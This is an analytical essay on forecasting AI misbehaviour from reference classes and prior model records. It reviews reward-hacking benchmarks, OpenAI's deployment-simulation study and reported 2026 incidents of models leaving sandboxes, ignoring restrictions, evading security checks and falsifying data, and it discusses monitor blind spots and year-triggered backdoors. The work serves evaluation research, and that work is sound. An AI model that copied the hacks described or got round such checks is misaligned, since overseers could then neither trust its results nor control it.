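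The reference class of known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovas, gives an average risk of about 0.005 percent over fifty years. The class of species that died out because a newly capable species arose gives an average of 6.7 percent, more than a thousand times as much. Estimates can also vary greatly within a class. For inventions that once looked threatening, none of which has wiped out humanity, Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and gets estimates from 0.6 to 6.3 percent, partly because inventions can be counted singly or in categories. No extinctions among 80 inventions gives 0.5/81, or 0.6 percent, while no extinctions among 7 categories gives 0.5/8, or 6.3 percent.

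Critics of such exercises complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a high or low estimate depends on. Here, people who estimate a high risk rely mostly on what humans did to other animals.

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that extinction by AI has no suitable reference class, so forecasters have to choose one by intuition. They treat the suitability of a reference class as a matter of degree. An insurer can use past car accidents to predict future ones because much the same process produces both. Reward hacking is closer to car accidents than to extinction, since researchers can run a model on the same task hundreds of times and count how often it happens. Even so,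 the measured rates of reward hacking don't agree well with one another.

### One model, many rates

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reported how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reward hacked on two sets of tasks: HCAST, which covers software work, and RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering. o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of HCAST runs. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, where o3 hacked in every run of one task. When METR asked for a fast program to run on a graphics processor, for example, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled a function needed to time the program properly.

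METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench than on HCAST because it could read the whole scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass and may have made o3 more likely to think of doing so. The tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent. METR also looked for hacks differently. On RE-Bench it inspected unusually high scores, then read every run in the task families where it had found a hack, whereas on HCAST it relied on another language model to flag suspicious runs. Differences in detection could therefore explain some of the 43-fold difference, though probably not most of it.

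In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. If the correct answer to a problem was 2, the altered test might require 3. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed must have cheated. Some tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and others from SWE-bench, where the model has to fix a fault in real software that spans many files.

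*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also used LiveCodeBench, but all but nine of its problems had an honest solution. Those nine were ambiguous, and their tests rejected valid answers. The instructions for one problem allowed many pairs of numbers, but its test accepted only 20250126 and 1. The table below gives results from these studies for o3 and its successor GPT-5. It also includes two results from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested models on longer jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs.

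| Model and tasks | Rate of hacking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o3, HCAST | 0.7% of runs | METR |
| o3, RE-Bench | 30.4% of runs | METR's figure, quoted by Gabor and colleagues |
| o3, standard multi-step tasks | 11.8% | Thaman |
| o3, harder versions of those tasks | 19.6% | Thaman |
| o3, SWE-bench with contradictory tests | 49% of tasks | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5, HCAST and RE-Bench together | 2.3% of 789 runs | METR's figure, quoted by Gabor and colleagues |
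| GPT-5, clear LiveCodeBench problems | 0.7% of 145 problems | Gabor and colleagues |
| GPT-5, ambiguous LiveCodeBench problems | 44.4% of 9 problems | Gabor and colleagues |
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench with one wrong test | 2.9% of tasks | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench with one wrong test | 76% of tasks | Zhong and colleagues |

Even small changes to a set-up can matter this much. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time when the prompt told it to implement the function and pass all the tests, and 1 percent of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On the original, solvable tasks, the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to performance, so a developer who checked only those would not have known that the wording affected how often the model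 cheated.

GPT-5's rate of reward hacking depends on what the model is doing, so no single number describes it. Anyone looking for models similar to a new one first has to specify what the new one will be doing.

### What the percentages count

Some of the disagreement between studies arises because they use different denominators. Most figures in the table are shares of runs or tasks, but these differ in whether the model had anything to exploit. If a model hacks 20 percent of the tasks that have a usable loophole, and one task in ten has one, its rate over all tasks is 2 percent. Thaman contrasts *ImpossibleBench*, which measures whether a model will fabricate a result when it has no alternative, with his own benchmark, which measures whether it will take a shortcut when it doesn't need to.

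Other studies don't report shares of runs at all. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) counts instances of hacking per run, which came to 1.6 for the model GLM-5.2. That could mean that every run contained one or two hacks, or that half the runs contained about three and the rest none. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use a gap between two pass rates. Their agents write large programs, such as a database, and can see tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the features. If v is the share of visible tests that a program passes and h the share of hidden tests, the "reward hacking gap" is

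Δ = v − h

With Anthropic's Claude Code, the average gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points. An agent that honestly tried to build a database but made mistakes in how the parts fit together would also have a gap, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude Code cheated in nearly half its runs. Gabor and colleagues checked by hand what caused such gaps in their own, much shorter problems. Of 14 submissions that passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones, 7 were reward hacks, 3 were rough heuristics, and 4 were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

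The studies also define hacking differently. In Gabor and colleagues' clear problems, Claude Code hard-coded answers 2.1 percent of the time. In another 20.7 percent, it wrote a program that worked for some inputs and guessed for the rest, such as by printing 0 whenever the input was large. Gabor and colleagues class this partial guessing as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Counting it as reward hacking would raise the rate to 22.8 percent. Thaman counts an agent as exploiting a leak if it merely reads a hidden file containing the answers. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, uses a more lenient standard for one group of tasks, where the data contain no real pattern to learn. Agents there often read the test answers and used them to compare candidate models, but the judges were told that this alone was not hacking. The judges flagged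 16.3 percent of cases in that group, compared with 57.1 percent overall.

It makes more sense for a forecaster to use only the studies whose counting rule matches the question, even though this leaves fewer cases. An average of all these figures would have no clear meaning.

### Training, and the name on the model

Thaman held the tasks fixed and varied the model, so his results show more clearly how much the hacking rate depends on which models are in the class. Across 13 models from four companies, the rate ran from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two models at 0 percent may still hack occasionally, since the samples were modest and the 95 percent intervals extend up to 1.3 percent.

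The most useful comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which hacked 0.6 percent of the time. The two have the same architecture and initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3's interval, 0.1 to 2.6 percent, doesn't overlap with R1-Zero's, 10.0 to 18.5 percent. Thaman notes that the later training differed in more than one respect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But it shows that the hacking rates of two models with the same developer and base can differ by a factor of more than twenty. In the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, reinforcement learning for reasoning also raised the rate, though by a factor of less than three.

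The developer's name is a much worse guide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of the seven agents in *BAITBENCH*, at 76.1 percent. On CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of the models quoted in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, at 11 percent, and xAI's Grok had the highest, at 78 percent. The two Claude results come from different models on different tasks, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to the model and how much to the tasks. But a reference class of "Anthropic's models" could support very different forecasts.

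When both the tasks and the type of model are similar, the rates can be fairly close. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with an attempt to cheat ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. This is less than a twofold difference, while the rates for GPT-5 alone in the table above differ a hundredfold. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

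### Whether to group models by capability

Rogero noted that more capable models generally hacked more on *ImpossibleBench* and less on *SpecBench*. This complicates defining a reference class by capability, which seems natural because the next model will usually be more capable than the last.

These opposite results come partly from how the two measures are defined. *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful cheating, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as an honest one. METR found that many of o3's attempts to cheat on RE-Bench failed, and some of the answers Claude Code hard-coded in Gabor and colleagues' study failed even the visible tests. On *SpecBench*, nearly every model passes the visible tests, so the gap depends almost entirely on how well a model's program does on the hidden ones. A weaker model will therefore have a larger gap even if it is no more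 inclined to cheat.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts attempts whether or not they succeed, which avoids both problems. It reports no clear trend with capability, but five models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time among the models they tested, but point out that a fixed set of problems gets easier as models improve. Models might be hacking on harder problems instead of hacking less often.

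Thaman's results make it a serious possibility that the rate of hacks depends on a task's difficulty relative to the model's ability. He gave the same models harder versions of his tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more distractions, but the same shortcuts. An honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12. No model's rate fell, and the two Claude models with no hacks on the standard tasks now had rates of 1.8 and 1.2 percent. If so, neither capability nor difficulty alone will define a good reference class. Comparing releases is further complicated in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) because its models did not all have the same access to the internet or to the history of the code they were fixing, where an agent may find the answer.

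### Adding the model's own record

Nobody has to rely on the class alone once the new model has run. Let μ be the rate in the reference class and m the weight given to the class, measured in cases. If the new model has failed k times in n runs of its own, the expected rate for its next run is

(mμ + k)/(m + n)

This is the earlier formula for a Beta prior, with a = mμ and b = m(1 − μ). Statisticians call the approach partial pooling because it falls between ignoring the class (m = 0) and assuming that every member has the same rate (m = ∞).

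The choice of reference class matters most when there is little direct evidence about the new model. If m = 20 and the model has not failed in 100 runs, a forecaster whose class has a failure rate of 5 percent will expect a rate of 0.8 percent, and one whose class has a rate of 30 percent will expect 5 percent. Their forecasts still differ by a factor of six. If the model has instead failed 10 times in 1,000 runs, the forecasts are 1.1 and 1.6 percent, a difference that would change few decisions. After n runs the forecasts differ by 5/(20 + n), so it takes 480 runs to bring them within one percentage point, however many of those runs fail.

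Data can settle such a disagreement quickly. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of the 475 runs in AISI's exercises. Two forecasters who had started from o3's 0.7 percent on HCAST and GPT-5's 76 percent on altered SWE-bench tasks, both with m = 20, would now expect cheating in 13.6 and 16.6 percent of further runs, respectively.

The weight m should depend on how alike the members of the class are. If their rates have a mean of μ and a variance of v, the matching Beta distribution has

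m = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1

Thaman's 13 models have a mean rate of 4.6 percent and a standard deviation of 4.7 points, which gives an m of about 19. The five he classes as reasoning models trained mainly by reinforcement learning have a mean of 9.6 percent and a standard deviation of 3.1 points, which gives an m of about 88. Chance variation in the measured rates makes both values of m somewhat too low. The narrower class therefore deserves more than four times the weight, although it has fewer than half as many members. But an estimate of spread from only five models is very rough.

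The formula also assumes that runs are independent, and they often aren't. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents that played a series of text games and remembered the earlier ones. An agent that had already hacked a game was substantially more likely than average to hack another. If each series has ten games and the correlation between any two of them is 0.5, a hundred games contain about as much information as 18 independent ones (100/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). If none of the hundred involved a hack, the two forecasters above would then expect 2.6 and 15.7 percent, instead of 0.8 and 5 percent.

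A more serious mistake is to treat runs on one kind of task as direct evidence about another. If a forecaster used 1,000 HCAST runs of o3, 7 of which contained hacks, to predict its hacking rate on RE-Bench, the formula would give 1.3 percent, even with a class rate of 30 percent and m = 20. The true rate was about 30 percent. The class rate was accurate, but the model's own record pulled the estimate far too low because it came from tasks with fewer opportunities to hack.

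### Choosing a class

The evidence suggests grouping models by training method rather than by developer, and probably rather than by general capability. A model trained mainly by reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks belongs with others trained that way, whoever made them. AISI likewise attributes the pattern in its results largely to the details of training. But developers publish few of those details, so outsiders often have to guess which models are alike.

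The reference class should also match the new system's tasks, including their difficulty. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, the automated check flagged most runs on a task built around the BFCL benchmark, while no agent hacked in any run on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A company that plans to give its agent large, difficult jobs should not use a rate measured on short, easy ones.

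Opportunity should be considered separately because a developer can change it without changing the model. Thaman moved the grading out of the agents' reach, removed files that gave away answers, and added checks on intermediate steps. The average rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before. Zhong and colleagues brought cheating close to zero by hiding the tests, but the models also did worse on the solvable tasks. When they instead let the models report a task as impossible and stop, GPT-5's rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Warnings are less dependable than any of these changes. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6 points. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the new system can see its tests, alter them or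 refuse the task, and look for past runs under the same conditions.

These criteria all depend on resemblance, which people can dispute indefinitely. A better way to choose a reference class is to test how well each one predicts models left out of it. This means removing each model from the data in turn and predicting its rate of unanticipated behaviour from the average rate of the other models in its class.

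Thaman's overall rates allow a small test of how the reference class affects predictions. Predicting each model's rate from the other twelve gives an average error of 4.2 percentage points. Using only other models by the same company gives an error of 4.4 points, so knowing the company doesn't help. This is mainly because the rate for each of the two DeepSeek models is a very poor predictor of the other's. Splitting the 13 models into the five reasoning models and the remaining eight reduces the error to 2.2 points.

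This result favours training method, but the test gave it an advantage. Thaman described the groups in the same paper that reported the rates, and noted that some models with intermediate rates seemed to have had intermediate training. A fair test would fix the classes before measuring the models to be predicted. It would also hold out tasks as well as models, because all 13 models worked on the same tasks. A class that predicts a new model's rate to within 2 points on familiar tasks could still be wrong by 30 points on a task where the model can read its own scoring code.

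## Whether one model's record predicts the next model's behaviour

When a company replaces one model with another, the old model is an obvious reference class for the new one. Most users will keep asking for the same things, and the company already has a huge number of the old model's conversations. The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one did in deployment, which Williams and colleagues call the previous-rate baseline. In their study of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, they found this baseline hard to beat, even with a far more laborious forecast.

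### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The laborious method, deployment simulation, starts from users' conversations with the older model. The researchers pick a user's message at random and remove everything after it, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. A separate model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show each category is the forecast for that category. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on the new model's real conversations to test the forecast.

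The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine include making up facts, falsely claiming to have finished a task, and "confirmation hacking", in which the model asks for needless confirmation instead of continuing the task.

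The main test was on GPT-5.4. The simulation replayed GPT-5.2's conversations using the new model, and the baseline assumed that GPT-5.2's rates would carry over unchanged. The researchers also tried a forecast based on "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They converted a model's failure rate on those prompts into a rate for ordinary use by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. Three points are a weak basis for a forecast, and this method was less accurate than the baseline.

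### The test on GPT-5.4

The table gives rates per 100,000 turns for eight of the 20 categories. The first column of figures is also the previous-rate forecast for GPT-5.4.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
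| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. For a forecast rate p and an actual rate r, the loss per turn is

L = −r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

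which is lowest when p equals r. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than the baseline's. The researchers then took the 20 differences in loss and calculated their average for every possible way of switching the signs. If neither method were better, an average at least as favourable to the simulation would turn up 66 percent of the time (p = 0.66). The test therefore gives no support to the claim that the simulation is better, although with only 20 categories it could easily miss a modest advantage.

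The average depends heavily on fabricated facts, the most common category, where the simulation's forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5 and the baseline's by a factor of 1.2. Because the category is so common, this error raised the simulation's average loss, relative to the baseline's, more than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking did. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the lower average loss. Correcting one number in this category also changed the result considerably. The researchers had originally recorded GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7, and with the wrong figure the simulation did better in 12 categories and p was 0.20. Even the correct figures may be unreliable, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a later model, warns that removing personal details from conversations may produce false positives for fabricated facts.

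Measuring the errors as factors leads to much the same conclusion. OpenAI puts the median error of its simulation forecasts at a factor of 1.5. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, the baseline's median error was also about 1.5. The baseline's worst error was about fivefold, for extremist content, while the simulation's was 21-fold.

OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation had a smaller error than the baseline in eight of these, but in only three of the nine steadier categories. This split favours the simulation because the baseline's error is by definition the size of the change, so selecting the categories that changed most also selects those where the baseline did worst. Nobody can select them that way before a release, but a developer can see where the simulation forecasts a change by a factor of at least 1.5. By the published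 rates, it forecast such a change in eight categories and came closer than the baseline in four of them.

The simulation did better at predicting direction. Across three releases, harmful-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* highlights this comparison and does not mention the previous-rate baseline, which always forecasts no change and so can't predict a direction.

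Lying about tools and calculator hacking show how hard it would be to choose between the methods in advance. Lying about tools, which means inventing or misreporting what a tool returned, rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 turns, against a simulated forecast of 198. Calculator hacking, which means using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search, rose from 11 to 35, against a simulated forecast of 1.7. The baseline forecast of no change was too low by a factor of about 3.2 in both cases. Before the release, a developer would have seen the simulation forecast a threefold rise in the first category and a more than sixfold fall in the second, with no indication that the second forecast was wrong.

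### How steady a model's record is

A replay can mispredict a new model's behaviour because the new model's users ask for different things, or because the replay differs technically from real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The two replays differ only because of the users' requests, and GPT-5.4's replay of its own conversations differs from its real behaviour only because of the technical set-up. The technical set-up caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly realistic set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the replays ran through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this.

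This suggests that requests changed little enough between these releases for a predecessor's conversations to remain useful. But for the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during this period, which may explain some of the weekly variation. A forecaster who uses "the previous rate" therefore has to decide which weeks to count. The researchers used a long window but later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been better.

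Rates also don't move steadily in one direction. The rate for hate was 11 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5, 38 with GPT-5.1, 18 with GPT-5.2 and 39 with GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.1 would have been a much better guide to GPT-5.4 than its immediate predecessor was. Averaging the two earlier models wouldn't reliably have helped. Across the nine harmful-content categories with rates for all four models, the average was closer to GPT-5.4's rate than GPT-5.2's was in five and further away in four.

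Across the same nine categories, the rate changed by less than a factor of two in 19 of 27 comparisons between one model and the next. The largest change was an 18-fold rise in extremist content from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, though only to 2 per 100,000 turns. Whether the simulation predicted better than the previous model's rate depended partly on the release. Its error was smaller in eight of the nine categories for GPT-5.1, when several rates had jumped, compared with three for GPT-5.2 and seven for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.2, its forecasts for self-harm and for help with violent crime were each too low by a factor of about four, although the real rates had hardly changed.

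### New kinds of misbehaviour

The previous-rate baseline gives no forecast for a type of misbehaviour that nobody has counted. One could estimate how often a new release brings a novel type. Williams and colleagues know of one significant novel type among the three successors to GPT-5 in the study, the calculator hacking that began with GPT-5.1. That is one release in three, and the rate would be the same if the same model's fondness for goblins were also counted.

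If we assume beforehand that every rate is equally likely, the Beta rule gives an expected rate of 40 percent for the next release after one in three releases, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 81 percent. The sceptic who starts from Beta(2, 18) would expect 13 percent. Three releases are very little evidence, and these came from one company within four months.

Replaying an earlier model's conversations with a new model can reveal a new type of unanticipated behaviour before release, which a table of old rates cannot. The researchers report that their automated audit would have found calculator hacking in replies that GPT-5.1 wrote to GPT-5's users. But they ran this check in retrospect, on a fairly common behaviour, and they accept that it is limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

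Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no novel type. They had assumed that the audit would catch any type that appeared at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 turns. A type that occurs in 0.00286 percent of turns should appear about 20 times, and has a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such types, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5 percent. On these assumptions, GPT-5.4 probably had no novel type that occurred in more than about 0.003 percent of turns.

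A behaviour occurring at that threshold rate would still have a 94 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 turns, and would appear about 29 times in a million.

It may be too generous to assume that the audit catches every behaviour that appears ten times. If it recognised only half of the cases and still needed to recognise ten, the threshold would double to about 0.006 percent. OpenAI has tested something similar on a different monitor, which rates coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. When researchers removed a category's description from the monitor's instructions, it still rated 95 percent of the level 3 cases in that category at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed many serious cases of a type that nobody had described to the monitor. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi was "very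 not confident" that the tests in that system card would detect new alignment problems.

### Whose models, graders and conversations

OpenAI made the models in the study, the model that graded them and the list of categories. The grader had passed earlier checks, but any fault it shared with the models it graded could distort the forecast and the measured rate in the same way, so that they agreed but were both wrong. For categories such as deception, the grader also relied on the models' written reasoning to show what they were doing.

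The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all use through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or through other companies' software. The rates therefore describe ordinary chat, and the researchers don't claim that they cover models with new abilities to act.

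The researchers made only some of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They registered one set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team saw the results. Neither set clearly beat the previous-rate baseline (p = 0.64 and 0.20). Against Challenging Prompts, p was 0.13 for the original set and 0.006 for the revised set, but the latter rose to 0.047 when the researchers corrected a mistake that had put Challenging Prompts at a disadvantage. They made that correction after seeing the results, so they caution against treating the final figure as confirmation.

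No outside group appears to have published a replication yet. OpenAI tested one way that outsiders could attempt it, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from replaying 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 64 percent of the time about which of two models would do better. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95 percent of them were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. If an outsider forecast 20 cases per 100,000 turns, the real rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 220. Only the developer could check the forecast, because outsiders can't see the real conversations.

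### Coding agents and the failures of July 2026

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent edits files and contacts other systems. An unreleased model with real access to those systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the systems' responses, using a copy of the code and a record of what originally happened. In a test with about 120,000 of its employees' Codex tasks, a judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the replayed one 49.5 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

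OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It found the new model slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. For example, GPT-5.5 more often ignored limits that users had set on changes to their code, and more often took action when they had only asked a question. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model attempted actions users had not asked for, though at low absolute rates. In June, thezvi described in *GPT-5.6* an "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions" in Sol, the model's largest version. He also reported that Micah Carroll, who co-wrote the simulation study, found the model's misbehaviour in coding concerning. Up to this point, GPT-5.5's record was a reasonable guide to the kind of misbehaviour its successor would show.

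The record was a much poorer guide to a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes failures that appeared during limited use inside the company and that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they ran, but the new model often kept trying. It once got round the restrictions to post its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only to the company's internal chat. In another case, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on.

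OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions instead of each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases that it judged to be minor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions involved misbehaviour, so these examples don't provide a rate, but they show the danger of relying on a clean record. If earlier models had tried to leave the sandbox in none of 1,000 similar runs, the previous-rate baseline, with the study's usual adjustment for zero counts, would have forecast an attempt rate of about 0.05 percent for a model that "often" kept trying.

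OpenAI calls the failures novel and concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". They were new to its tests, but thezvi considers it the most classic alignment failure for a system to ignore its instructions and restrictions in order to complete a task. By that standard, people had foreseen this general kind of failure but not its details, as with the boat's circling.

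The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed the next day, also fell outside the record of ordinary use. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a more capable unreleased model and versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without their usual guardrails escaped from an isolated environment during a test of cyber skills and broke into a Hugging Face database.

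None of the 20 categories in the simulation study covers breaking into another company's systems, so even perfect forecasts for all of them would have given no warning. The timing would also have been wrong, because the main study forecasts behaviour after a public release, and neither the long-running model nor the models that attacked Hugging Face were versions the public could use. To warn of such failures, a company would have to forecast the model's behaviour before its own staff and test systems start running it. The method for coding agents could in principle allow this.

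### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of the next major model, Astra, which was released in September. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each replayed the final part of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's at 3 or higher, meaning that a reasonable user would not expect the conduct and would strongly object to it. Minor misbehaviour also fell, from 19.5 percent of tasks with Sol to 13.6 percent with Astra, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

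Replaying the same tasks with both models measures change better than comparing a replay with real use, because a technical fault that affects both models equally cancels out. In the earlier study, the simulated harassment rates were 37.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both simulated rates were too low, so comparing GPT-5.4's replay with GPT-5.2's real rate would have been misleading.

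Sol and Astra differed by far more than a factor of two in some of the tests that OpenAI reports. When a warning blocked them, Sol looked for a way round it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. In a test by Apollo Research, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a difference of more than 200-fold. A prediction that Astra would behave like Sol in these tests would have been badly wrong, though the tests do not measure rates in ordinary use.

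One likely reason is that the company had changed how it trains its models, including the data mix and how it grades behaviour, and had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. The previous-rate baseline doesn't account for such responses to an earlier model's failures. It should therefore work best for faults that nobody tries to fix, and tend to overestimate the rate of faults that a company has just made a priority. But the improvement may not extend to every situation. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked systems outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out.

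It is also less certain that Astra behaved in the simulation as it would in real use. It showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious cases when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, but this excludes only the tasks where a model put its awareness into words. It is also unclear which way awareness distorts the results. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports OpenAI's finding that models which reason more about how they are being graded or monitored obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

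The monitor also reads a model's written reasoning, and Astra's is shorter and less likely to contain incriminating evidence than Sol's. If the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60 percent of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 for Sol and 57 for Astra, and the reduction would be 30 percent instead of 53 percent. These detection rates are hypothetical, because OpenAI doesn't report separate rates for the two models on these tasks.

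OpenAI has also changed the conditions in which it trains and tests its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal use that involves tools. If the next model breaks out of its sandbox less often, it may be less inclined to try, or the sandbox may be harder to escape. The new rate alone would not show which, and someone who ran the same model with weaker restrictions could not rely on that rate.

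## Estimating failures that have not yet been seen

Before releasing a model, a company may test thousands of times for a sandbox escape and never see one. Even so, it may have run too few trials to tell how rare escapes are. The model may also have a fault that the company has no test for, because nobody has thought of it. Since the company doesn't know what to count in that case, it can only try to estimate how much misbehaviour its tests don't cover.

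### No failures in n trials

If a known kind of failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three: after n trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3 percent. "Confidence" means that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing the clean record. The probability that this system's rate is below 0.3 percent also depends on the prior.

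The rule of three gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. A model that never fails will pass 1,000 test runs, and one that fails once in 10,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of passing them, so both will usually get the same bound. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million takes 30 million runs without a failure.

The bound is too low if some failures go undetected or the trials are not independent. If a monitor catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. For the agents that remembered earlier text games, if a hundred games give only as much information as 18 independent ones, seeing no hacking bounds the hacking rate at about 15 percent instead of 3 percent.

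The trials must also resemble later use. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton (2025) for the research organisation FAR.AI, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests in 2026 would find no failures, so the rule of three would give a very low bound on the failure rate, but that bound would stop applying in 2032.

### Forecasting the worst query

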